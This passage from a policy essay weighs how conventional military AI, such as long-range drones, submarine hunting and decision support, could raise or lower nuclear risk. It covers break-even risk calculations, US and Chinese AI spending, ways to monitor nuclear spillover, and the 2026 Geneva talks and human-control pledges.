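The same reasoning counts against handing nuclear decisions to AI, because the gains are smaller. Singer compares conventional targeting to finding a needle in a moving haystack, and nuclear targeting to setting fire to a haystack sitting in a field.

The possible loss is also far larger. Suppose that automating part of the launch process is worth $1 billion a year, and that a nuclear war would do $100 trillion of damage. The automation does more harm than good, on average, if it raises the yearly chance of nuclear war by more than 1 in 100,000. As with missile warning, no test could show that the added risk was that low, and nobody could count on learning from the first failure.

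### One side's strength is the other's weakness

The main objection to the case for investing is that conventional strength is relative. If one state's drones can defeat its rival's army, it may rely less on nuclear threats, but the rival may rely on them more. SIPRI notes that a nuclear-armed state that thinks its conventional forces are inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a war. NATO's Cold War plans also support this objection, since Soviet conventional strength gave NATO a reason to plan for early nuclear use.

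The effect of an investment therefore depends a lot on who makes it. If the weaker side catches up, it may rely less on nuclear weapons without making the other side desperate. If the stronger side moves further ahead, it gains less security and gives its rival more reason to compensate with nuclear weapons. But each side may believe it is the weaker one. In a war over Taiwan, American planners would worry about moving their forces across an ocean, while Chinese planners would worry about an opponent with several times as many nuclear warheads.

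Investment is easier to justify when the weapons are meant for defence. If a defender's drones sink an invasion fleet, the attacker's territory and nuclear forces are still intact, and it can end the war by going home. If long-range drones instead destroy the attacker's air defences and command posts, its leaders may fear for their own survival and see nuclear use as the lesser evil. Defensive weapons may still carry some nuclear risk, because a leader whose invasion fails may also fear losing power at home.

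A rival that feels weak can build more nuclear weapons as well as plan to use them earlier. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can weigh better deterrence against a rival's greater reliance on nuclear weapons. Suppose the chance of a major war between two nuclear powers is 1 percent a year, and 5 percent of such wars would go nuclear. The yearly chance of nuclear war is then

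0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

Now suppose an AI programme strengthens deterrence and cuts the chance of a major war to 0.8 percent. If 5 percent of wars would still go nuclear, the nuclear risk falls to 1 in 2,500. But the programme may also make the rival more likely to use nuclear weapons once a war has begun. If *s* is the new share of wars that would go nuclear, the benefit disappears when

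0.008 × *s* = 0.0005, that is, when *s* = 6.25 percent.

Above that share, the programme makes major wars rarer but nuclear war more likely. At 8 percent, for example, the risk of nuclear war is about 1 in 1,560 a year.

All these figures are invented, but the calculation shows that the result depends on whether the programme cuts the chance of war by a larger factor than it raises the share of wars that go nuclear. The starting chance of war affects how much is at stake but not the break-even share.

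| Cut in the chance of a major war | Rise in the nuclear share that cancels the benefit | Break-even share, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% |

A programme that improves deterrence only slightly is therefore justified only if it causes almost no spillover. Nobody can measure either effect directly. If the annual chance of a major war fell from 1 to 0.8 percent, the average wait for one would grow from 100 years to 125, a difference that would take longer than a lifetime to observe. Governments must instead rely on indirect evidence, such as wargames and warning signs in a rival's behaviour. A defence ministry that wants a programme also has a motive to overestimate the deterrence benefit and underestimate the spillover.

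The calculation assumes that nuclear war can only grow out of a major conventional war, but the false alarm that Petrov dealt with in 1983 came in peacetime. If a rival adopted launch on warning out of fear of the programme, and this added 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of nuclear war by mistake, the added risk would cancel the whole benefit even if the share stayed at 5 percent.

The benefit may also be temporary. Suppose the programme at first cuts the annual chance of war from 1 percent to 0.8 percent but raises the chance that a war turns nuclear from 5 percent to 6 percent. The annual nuclear risk falls slightly, from 0.05 percent to 0.048 percent. A few years later the rival has copied the programme, and the chance of war returns to 1 percent. If both sides now make decisions faster and track each other's missiles more closely, the chance that a war turns nuclear may stay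 at 6 percent. The annual nuclear risk would then be 0.06 percent, higher than before either side invested.

Preventing conventional wars has value in itself, so a government might accept some added nuclear risk to do it. How much risk it would accept depends on how bad it thinks a nuclear war would be. If a nuclear war were 10 times as bad as a conventional one, the programme would reduce total expected harm as long as the nuclear share stayed below about 9 percent. If it were 100 times as bad, the limit would be 6.5 percent, barely above the original figure.

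### Racing against a rival you can't measure

A government may invest even if it expects the programme to raise nuclear risk, because it thinks its rival will invest anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two countries decide whether to race to build AI that matches the best humans at everything. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

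Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because racing creates dangers of its own. Suppose their example is changed slightly so that added nuclear risk lowers a country's score by *c* points if it races. If the rival holds back, racing scores 4 − *c* and holding back scores 3, so racing is better only when *c* is below 1. If the rival races, racing scores 2 − *c* and holding back scores 0, so racing is better when *c* is below 2. When *c* is between 1 and 2, each country therefore prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but to race if the other races.

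A government in that position needs to know what its rival is doing, which is unusually hard with AI. Analysts can count a rival's ships, tanks and missiles and estimate what they can do. Singer points out that they can also estimate its data centre capacity, but not how well its software would perform in battle. Even hidden differences between nuclear missiles were easier to check. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of inspectors who measured neutrons to tell the Soviet SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No physical measurement can reveal what a neural network will do.

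Governments that can't measure a threat may exaggerate it. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers, and then more missiles, than the United States, but neither gap existed. Singer thinks AI will make such fears worse because leaders see falling behind as a total defeat. Yet Germany's fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War, even though Germany had launched 17 large warships before the war and Britain had launched 29. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads. Singer doubts that leaders would tolerate a gap of that size in AI.

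The arms-race objection is strongest against secret programmes that could threaten a rival's nuclear forces. It is much weaker against hospital software or guns that shoot down drones over an air base, because a rival has little reason to match them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that each side can influence what the other does.

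### Which uses carry the most nuclear risk?

Military AI covers activities too different for a single verdict to be of much use. Its conventional uses can be roughly ranked by how they could lead to nuclear war.

| Use | Main benefit | Possible effect on nuclear risk | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, maintenance, office work | Lower costs, better care | Almost none | Very low |
| Logistics | Faster supply and movement | Faster mobilisation may alarm a rival | Low |
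| Defence of bases against drones | Protects people, aircraft and radars | May help nuclear forces survive | Low, possibly beneficial |
| Short-range battlefield drones | Can stop an invasion cheaply | Runaway exchanges, attacks on launchers that might be nuclear | Low to moderate |
| Intelligence and decision support | A faster and fuller picture of a war | Mislabelled targets, bad advice in a crisis | Moderate, or high in a nuclear crisis |
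| Long-range strike | Can destroy distant missiles and command posts | Damage to shared systems, fear of a disarming attack | High |
| Submarine hunting | Protects ships | May threaten missile submarines | High |

Logistics is low on the scale but not always harmless. Singer recalls that before 1914, many people believed railways (a logistics technology) and fast-firing artillery gave the attacker a decisive advantage, and that this belief helped push countries quickly into war. Both inventions actually helped the defence.

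Defending bases against drones might lower nuclear risk. If Russia had protected its bombers better, Operation Spider's Web would have destroyed fewer of them. A government that expects its bombers and radars to survive has less reason to act hastily. Defending a whole country against nuclear missiles, however, can make a first strike more tempting.

The two uses at the bottom of the table are dangerous even though AI probably cannot disarm the United States or Russia, because a rival only has to fear that it could. These uses often have real conventional purposes too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its defence spending bill, lists an extra $350 million for sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. The US Navy needs them to protect its ships, but they could also help it track a Chinese missile submarine.

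The order can also change with range and location. A battlefield drone with a range of 20 km usually can't reach a strategic bomber base, but a drone with the same software and a range of 1,500 km might attack one. Approval should therefore depend on what a system could reach and attack, not only on its official purpose. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends approval in tiers according to risk. High-risk uses, including military decision support and systems close to nuclear ones, would also need independent review, records for auditors and tests of how people use them.

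The case for investment is convincing for medicine, maintenance, most logistics and base defence, because these uses add little nuclear risk or even reduce it. It is fairly good for short-range drones that help a defender hold territory. For long-range strike and submarine hunting, supporters would have to show that the programmes greatly improve deterrence, since they could plausibly raise the share of wars that go nuclear by a quarter or more.

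### What the United States wants to buy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy aimed at "Military AI Dominance". In an official announcement, the department promised an "AI-first" force and seven fast-moving projects. One of them, Swarm Forge, will test new ways of fighting with and against AI.

The money came in April. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy.

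| Part of the request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, such as computing centres | 46.0 |
| Buying uncrewed systems for air, sea and land | 16.9 |
| Defence against drones at more than 250 sites | 14.4 |
| Logistics for autonomous forces | 13.5 |
| Software that lets autonomous systems work together | 4.5 |
| Training and personnel | 4.3 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
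| AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance | 0.5 |

For comparison, the Belfer Center cites an estimate that global spending on military AI was $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion in 2028, though that estimate probably uses a narrower definition. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, bringing the total for drones and defences against them to over $74 billion, slightly more than the $71.4 billion requested for nuclear forces.

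More than half of the $53.6 billion drone programme would go to logistics and defence against drones. Defence against drones seems to have low spillover. The logistics network is meant to supply autonomous systems in wartime, so its spillover depends on what those systems attack. The $46 billion of computing could run maintenance software or search satellite images for missile launchers. A Chinese official reading the budget can't tell how much of the money would threaten China's nuclear forces, and may assume the worst.

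Congress is unlikely to provide most of this money. The $102.5 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that on 5 December the White House budget director acknowledged that reconciliation was probably no longer an option, though the administration is looking for alternatives. The Senate committee's bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems.

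The Pentagon's request would have raised the budget of its autonomous warfare office from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The House committee's bill would give the office $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Even that would more than quadruple its current budget.

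An AI programme should be compared with whatever the same money would otherwise buy, which may also affect nuclear risk. The Pentagon may give up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for drones if extra funding from reconciliation does not arrive, its technology chief told Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*. That could reduce nuclear risk if cheap, short-range drones replaced long-range strike weapons. But the Pentagon is still pursuing long-range attack. In December it set up a team to design long-range targeting and strike processes, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*.

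### What China says it is building

China publishes much less. Its official defence budget for 2026 is 1.909 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion), up 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China to spend 7% more on defence amid a widening graft purge* (2026). That total does not show how much goes to AI, and analysts say it excludes research and development, which would include much of the AI work. Outside estimates differ widely from the official figures. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States.

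China's priorities are clearer than its spending. In March, Premier Li Qiang promised to speed up the development of "advanced combat capabilities", according to Reuters' *China boosts defence spending 7% in drive to modernise by 2035* (2026). The defence minister repeated the promise in July, according to *China's defense chief vows to speed up development of advanced combat capabilities* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

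The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* notes that China's five-year plan for 2026–30 refers to unmanned and "intelligent" warfare in a section on advanced combat forces. Earlier five-year plans under Xi Jinping did not cover this subject, according to the paper. Janes also finds that the new plan emphasizes AI, autonomous systems and networked information.

According to Singer, the Chinese military hopes to use these technologies for drone swarms that can overwhelm an enemy's defences, and for software that helps commanders quickly attack the chain of sensors, communications and weapons an enemy needs to strike back. Near Taiwan, the swarms would be mainly a conventional danger, but attacks on sensors and communications could create a nuclear one, because some of the American satellites involved also warn of nuclear attack. The budget does not show how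 China divides its money between the swarms and the software, so American planners have to guess, much as Chinese planners have to guess about the $46 billion of American computing.

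## How could the nuclear effects of conventional AI be monitored?

The United States and China can each watch what the other does with its nuclear forces, though neither can inspect the other's targeting software. If American AI makes Chinese leaders doubt that their missiles would survive an attack, they may eventually change how they operate them, for example by sending launchers out of their bases more often. A government can also monitor itself, for example by measuring how often its officers reject bad advice from software in exercises. But most of these signs have several possible causes, and some of the most important appear late.

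### What to watch, and who could see it

The table matches the main routes to nuclear risk with things that somebody could observe. The times are rough estimates.

| Sign | Who could see it | How soon | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher alert, launchers or bombers leaving their bases | Intelligence services, and outside researchers in part | Hours to days | An exercise, an unrelated crisis, fear of ordinary air raids |
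| More submarine patrols | Navies and intelligence services | Weeks to months | New boats, repair schedules |
| More warheads or silos | Intelligence services, outside researchers | Years | Desire for status, a rival's nuclear weapons or missile defences |
| Doctrine with wider conditions for nuclear use | Anyone, if the state publishes it | On publication | An attempt to intimidate |
| New links between conventional and nuclear command systems | The owner's defence ministry and legislature | At the design stage | Replacement of old equipment |
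| Less time to decide | The owner's defence ministry | After each exercise | Faster enemy missiles |
| More false alarms, fewer human overrides | The owner's defence ministry | After each exercise | New sensors, better software |
| Incidents between uncrewed systems | Both armed forces | Minutes to days | More drones, better reporting |

Outsiders need a baseline to recognise a change. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that in January 2026 the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads, of which 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. That range is 100 warheads wide, so outside researchers could easily miss a change of a few dozen. The baseline is also getting worse, because Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal in 2021 and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the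 same.

Intelligence services know more, but they can also be wrong about how an arsenal will change. In 2020 the United States predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear warheads. According to SIPRI, the increase has still not happened.

The signs inside a government's own forces appear sooner, but they are easy to misread. If officers override their software less often, the software may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking it. Exercise planners can find out which by planting errors and counting how many the officers catch. They need to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If officers catch 16 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 percent. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration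 into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing people when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. It concerns nuclear systems, but the same tests would suit conventional ones.

Armed forces usually count a faster decision as a success. But slowness can help to calm a nuclear crisis by leaving room for diplomacy, one panelist argued at a February 2026 meeting described in FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). A ministry should therefore record how it uses any time that software saves. Nuclear risk may fall if software saves ten minutes of data processing and leaders spend them on deliberation, but it may rise if the ministry shortens the whole procedure by ten minutes.

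### China's requests for military AI

Outside researchers can sometimes learn what a military wants before it has it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's military published in 2023 and 2024, and found no requests for AI to make nuclear decisions. They picked out the requests with keywords and a language model, used the model to translate them, and read a large subset themselves.

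Several kinds of request still bear on nuclear risk. The military wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, track targets on land by combining satellite images and video, and work out satellites' orbits. Most targeting requests were for finding and tracking targets, and only a few were for checking whether a strike had worked. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

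Probasco and colleagues also suggest that China's military wants decision-support software partly because it doesn't trust the judgment of its officers. That could affect override rates, since an army that buys software for this reason may not encourage officers to overrule it.

The requests are weak evidence about what China has deployed. They exclude classified projects, and Probasco and colleagues left most requests for autonomous vehicles to a later study. Many were small and probably experimental. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor is meant to detect, so a request about satellite "targets" may not be about attacking satellites. Submarine-detection software, like the American sonobuoys, could serve conventional or nuclear purposes.

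A companion study used contracts that the military had awarded, which are one step closer to use. It covered 2,857 award notices and 1,560 suppliers, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*. But an award doesn't show that the product worked or that any unit adopted it.

The bigger problems for monitoring are that the study came out late and doesn't show trends. Many requests set deadlines of three to six months, but the study appeared about one to three years after the requests, so many of the projects had probably finished or failed by then. Probasco and colleagues also sensibly chose not to count requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so nobody can use the study to tell whether China's interest in submarine hunting is growing.

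This kind of source can also disappear. The requests are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check the study. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, similarly said it could not verify all of a different set of Chinese military tenders seen by the Jamestown Foundation.

### The American fail-safe review

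A government can examine its own nuclear forces much more closely than any outsider. The United States did so in 1992, when an independent committee under the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick looked for ways to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Andreasen (2024) reports in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that the committee set out more than 50 steps.

At least one of them led to a change. The committee considered coded electronic locks for nuclear weapons at sea. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports strong evidence in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) that the Pentagon had added them to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, but there is little public information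 about what came of the idea. Much of the report is still secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the 50 steps the government took.

Congress ordered a new review in a defence law for 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, its scope included nuclear weapons, the systems that command them and the systems that warn of an attack. The European Leadership Network expected publication in the summer of 2024. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* records that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing.

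Countries can conduct such reviews without negotiating with each other, which is a great advantage. NTI has held workshops on them with experts and officials from countries including China, India and Pakistan. But the reviews are limited in scope. American reviewers might discover that new software causes false alarms in American warning systems, but they would have much less reason to ask whether an American drone frightens China into adopting launch on warning. If drone reviews also ignore nuclear weapons, the nuclear effects of conventional AI can go unexamined.

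Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes that armed forces report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and submit to independent audits. Those reports would need to cover some conventional systems too. The Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal, could take on this work. The FAS memo proposes adding the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency to the council, which could then ask about a conventional programme's nuclear effects before money is spent on it.

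### One drone, from proposal to crisis

Suppose a country wants a drone that can fly 1,500 km, search for mobile missile launchers and attack them without an operator's approval. The military wants to use it against launchers with conventional missiles, but the country's rival carries some of its nuclear missiles on similar trucks.

Reviewers can change the drone most cheaply before it is bought. They should start by mapping the conventional launchers and the nuclear bases. If the launchers are within 300 km of the coast and the bases are at least 800 km inland, a drone with a range of 500 km could do most of what a longer-range one would, without being able to reach the bases from the coast. A fuel limit is also easier to trust than a software limit, because nobody can remove it with an update. A short range doesn't rule out attacks on nuclear bases, though, since Ukraine used trucks to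 bring short-range drones close to Russia's bomber bases.

The reviewers should then ask how the rival might respond. SIPRI recommends working out detailed scenarios in which conventional AI affects nuclear escalation. Specialists on the rival's nuclear forces could play its leaders in such a scenario, once with the drone and once without it. The ministry should also record how often the rival's launchers leave their bases now, as a baseline. An independent team should do all this because the ministry has a motive to underestimate spillover.

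The legislature should see the results before it votes. SIPRI (2026) warns that exceptional ways of funding defence make such scrutiny harder. The Pentagon's attempt to pay for its AI programme through reconciliation may be an example.

Testers have to check that the drone avoids forbidden targets as well as that it hits permitted ones. FAS distinguishes verification, which checks that engineers built a system to its specification, from validation, which checks that the system suits its real purpose. A drone that finds 95 percent of launchers might pass verification but fail validation because it also attacks nuclear ones. Testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the drone attacks a nuclear launcher less than once in 1,000 encounters. They would have to repeat many of these trials after a major software update.

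Most of those trials would have to be simulations, and a simulated rival may behave differently from a real one. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that no current model can capture a whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises are "crucial, yet insufficient".

The testers should also cut the drone's radio link. *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (Arms Control Association, 2024) calls for binding rules requiring autonomous weapons to switch themselves off when they lose contact with their operators. But an enemy could then defeat the drone by jamming it, which autonomy was meant to prevent. A compromise would let the drone keep attacking without contact only in areas where the military is confident there are no nuclear forces.

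After deployment, the drone's owner should log every lost link, every flight near a nuclear site and every software change. The logs would help detect what FAS calls function creep, when a military gradually uses a system for more sensitive tasks than it was approved for. A unit that bought the drone to find conventional launchers might start using it to track nuclear ones in peacetime, without anyone having decided that it should.

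A country with autonomous weapons should also watch its rival's behaviour. The Arms Control Association worries about the consequences if a country shows, in an exercise or a regional war, that its swarms can destroy mobile launchers. A rival that depends on retaliation might respond by putting more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning.

Comparing regions can help separate the drones' effect from other causes. Suppose the rival's launchers used to spend 10 days a month away from their bases. After the drones arrive, launchers within the drones' range spend 16 days away, and those outside it spend 14. Something else probably explains four of the six extra days, which leaves about two for the drones. This estimate would be too low if the rival expected the drones to move and dispersed all its launchers as a precaution.

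In a crisis, information goes out of date much faster. If the rival moves nuclear warheads, someone has to update the drones' maps within hours, including those of drones already in the air. Even unarmed drones could be dangerous, because the rival might mistake them for the start of an attack. SIPRI suggests hotlines and advance notification to reduce such risks. A commander could also pull the drones back when the rival raises its nuclear alert, but if the rival learned of that rule, it could raise its alert just to make the drones leave.

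The government should decide how to respond to bad findings before it spends much money. Rules like the following might be reasonable.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The drone attacks nuclear-capable launchers in tests | Redesign it, or require human approval for each attack |
| The drone keeps attacking outside its permitted area after losing contact | Redesign it and stop deployment until it passes new tests |
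| The drone could reach nuclear bases that it has no need to attack | Cut its range or base it farther away |
| The rival's launchers disperse mainly when the drones are near | Move the drones back and see whether the dispersal stops |
| Serious incidents continue after a redesign | Withdraw the drone |
| The rival adopts launch on warning, and good evidence points to the drone as a main cause | Withdraw the drone, or offer to limit it in return for a change in the rival's policy |

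Moving the drones back is an especially useful test because it reduces the danger while producing evidence. If the dispersal continues for months afterwards, the drones were probably not the main cause.

### Why good monitoring might still fail

Outsiders can't see a drone's software settings. The owner's own inspectors can check them in the drone's logs, but the owner will not want to show the logs to a rival, because the rival would also learn from them how to defeat the drone.

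Even good evidence can arrive too late. Suppose the government buys 200 drones a year, and the rival takes two years to decide on more silos and another two to build enough for satellites to show a clear pattern. By then the government will have 800 drones, along with factories and officers whose careers depend on them. FAS advises policymakers to ask whether evidence is likely to arrive before a risk is locked in. If the government watched only silos, the evidence would probably arrive too late. It would have a better chance of learning in time from wargames and the rival's military writings and procurement requests.

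Mixed causes make some signs nearly worthless. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that the drones are a major cause of the rival's fear. Then the rival builds more warheads. If it would do this 60 percent of the time when the drones were a major cause, and 40 percent of the time when they weren't, the analysts' estimate should rise only to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39 percent.

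Monitors would learn much more from a more specific reaction. Suppose the rival starts covering its launchers with material that defeats the drone's particular sensor. If it would do this 50 percent of the time when the drones were a major cause and only 5 percent of the time otherwise, the estimate would rise to 81 percent. China's build-up is closer to the less specific kind of reaction because it has many plausible causes. Monitors should therefore look for reactions that make sense only as a response to the system in question, even if those reactions are less dramatic than new silos.

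Monitoring can also cause some of the fear it is meant to detect. A government needs satellites and software that find launchers to see whether they are dispersing, and it could use the same tools to target them in an attack. Counting launchers at their bases once a week would be less threatening than tracking each one continuously, and would often be enough to show a change in behaviour.

The most avoidable failure in monitoring is to collect evidence and not act on it, which FAS calls "dashboard theater". American law has examples of how to prevent this. A statute published on GovInfo requires two senior commanders to assess at least once a year how well the nuclear command system could withstand cyberattacks. After the first assessment, Congress ordered the defence secretary to submit a plan for acting on it, with a schedule and the resources needed, according to Justia's *2021 US Code*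 (2021). A legislature could require the same for conventional AI and withhold the next year's funding until it received the plan.

Congress can also remove such duties. According to notes on the law reproduced by CustomsMobile, the defence secretary previously had to tell Congress about an anomaly in the nuclear command system within 14 days of learning of it, but a 2022 amendment removed that duty from the section.

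Fixed rules can also discourage reporting. If a drone must be withdrawn after a certain number of incidents, officers have a reason not to report the one that would trigger withdrawal. The drone's owner could reduce this problem by having the drone record incidents automatically and by punishing concealment more severely than the incident. It could also make the early responses mild, such as a temporary limit on where the drone may fly, so that reporting an incident does not immediately threaten the whole programme.

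## Which laws and agreements could limit the danger?

Governments discuss autonomous weapons and nuclear arms control in separate talks. The talks on autonomous weapons cover conventional arms and deal mostly with humanitarian law, which limits the harm that armed forces may do in war. Pledges about AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern the decision to launch. A conventionally armed drone that hunts nuclear missile launchers falls largely outside both the autonomous weapons talks and these pledges.

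Humanitarian law can't easily fill this gap. Anews lists its main requirements: armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. An early-warning radar on a remote hill is a military target with few civilians nearby. A commander could send an autonomous drone to destroy it without breaking any of these rules, even if the attack led the radar's owner to expect a nuclear strike. A lawyer might argue that the risk of nuclear war should count as potential harm to civilians when judging proportionality, but a commander would find it very hard to weigh a small and unknown chance of nuclear war against the value of one radar.

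Some of the technology also isn't a weapon, such as an unarmed drone that follows a missile submarine or software that recommends targets to an officer.

### The Geneva talks

The main talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The treaty's expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September 2026. The group's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

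The group finished that work on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other countries weakened the final text. It now covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law, and it no longer mentions the design and development of weapons. Omitting design and development matters for nuclear risk because a drone's range is easiest to limit while engineers are designing the drone. The group also removed a reference to traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack.

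In November 2025, the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution that named miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of autonomous weapons, by 156 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The committee voted on the subject again in 2026, shortly before the Geneva conference, and 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are recommendations and are not legally binding.

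The treaty's review conference, which takes place every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, though some press reports described the decision as the start of formal negotiations. The new mandate still goes further than the old one, because the group must now produce an instrument and not just its elements.

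The table gives the main positions. The three governments' positions come largely from diplomats' accounts in The Guardian, as summarised by RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

| Participant | Position at the conference |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposed a binding treaty and suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate, but looked for a compromise text |
| Russia | Opposed a binding treaty; diplomats accused it of deliberately delaying the talks |
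| China | Supported a new protocol, or was open to one |
| Red Cross | Wanted binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Wanted states to agree on a treaty within a year |

Israel, like Russia and the United States, was among the countries that blocked a binding outcome, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). RBC-Ukraine reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a voluntary agreement.

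China's support for a ban may be narrow. It abstained when the full General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2025. In a 2022 working paper, China listed the features of autonomous weapons that it considers unacceptable, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A ban written on those terms might therefore not cover a drone that its operator can switch off.

The Red Cross's proposed ban would also not cover most of the weapons that worry nuclear planners. A drone that hunts radars or missile launchers would fall under the proposed restrictions instead, because it targets objects, although it may kill the crew. These restrictions include limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. The limits are meant to protect civilians, but they could also keep such drones away from nuclear bases.

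### Promises to keep humans in control

In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the launch, but "informing" could cover much more, including missile warning and perhaps the software that shows a president how a conventional war is going. The three governments have not explained what "informing" includes.

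In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) quotes the White House as saying they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently, but set no rules for it. Either country could rely on AI for every fact behind a decision to launch and still keep the commitment, as long as a person made the decision.

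The next month, Congress put a similar principle into American law. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks to confirm that an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". That requirement would rule out a fully automatic dead hand. But the section is a statement of policy with no penalties or inspections, and it does not mention conventional weapons that threaten another country's nuclear forces.

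The General Assembly went further in December 2025, when it adopted a resolution demanding that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, despite their pledge three years earlier. They may have disliked a demand that covered whole systems and came from an assembly made up mostly of states without nuclear weapons, so their votes do not show that they want machines to make nuclear decisions.

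The first version of an American declaration on military AI, from February 2023, both covered autonomous weapons and repeated the 2022 nuclear pledge. The version that other countries endorsed that November left the pledge out.

The newest understanding does cover conventional war. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control".

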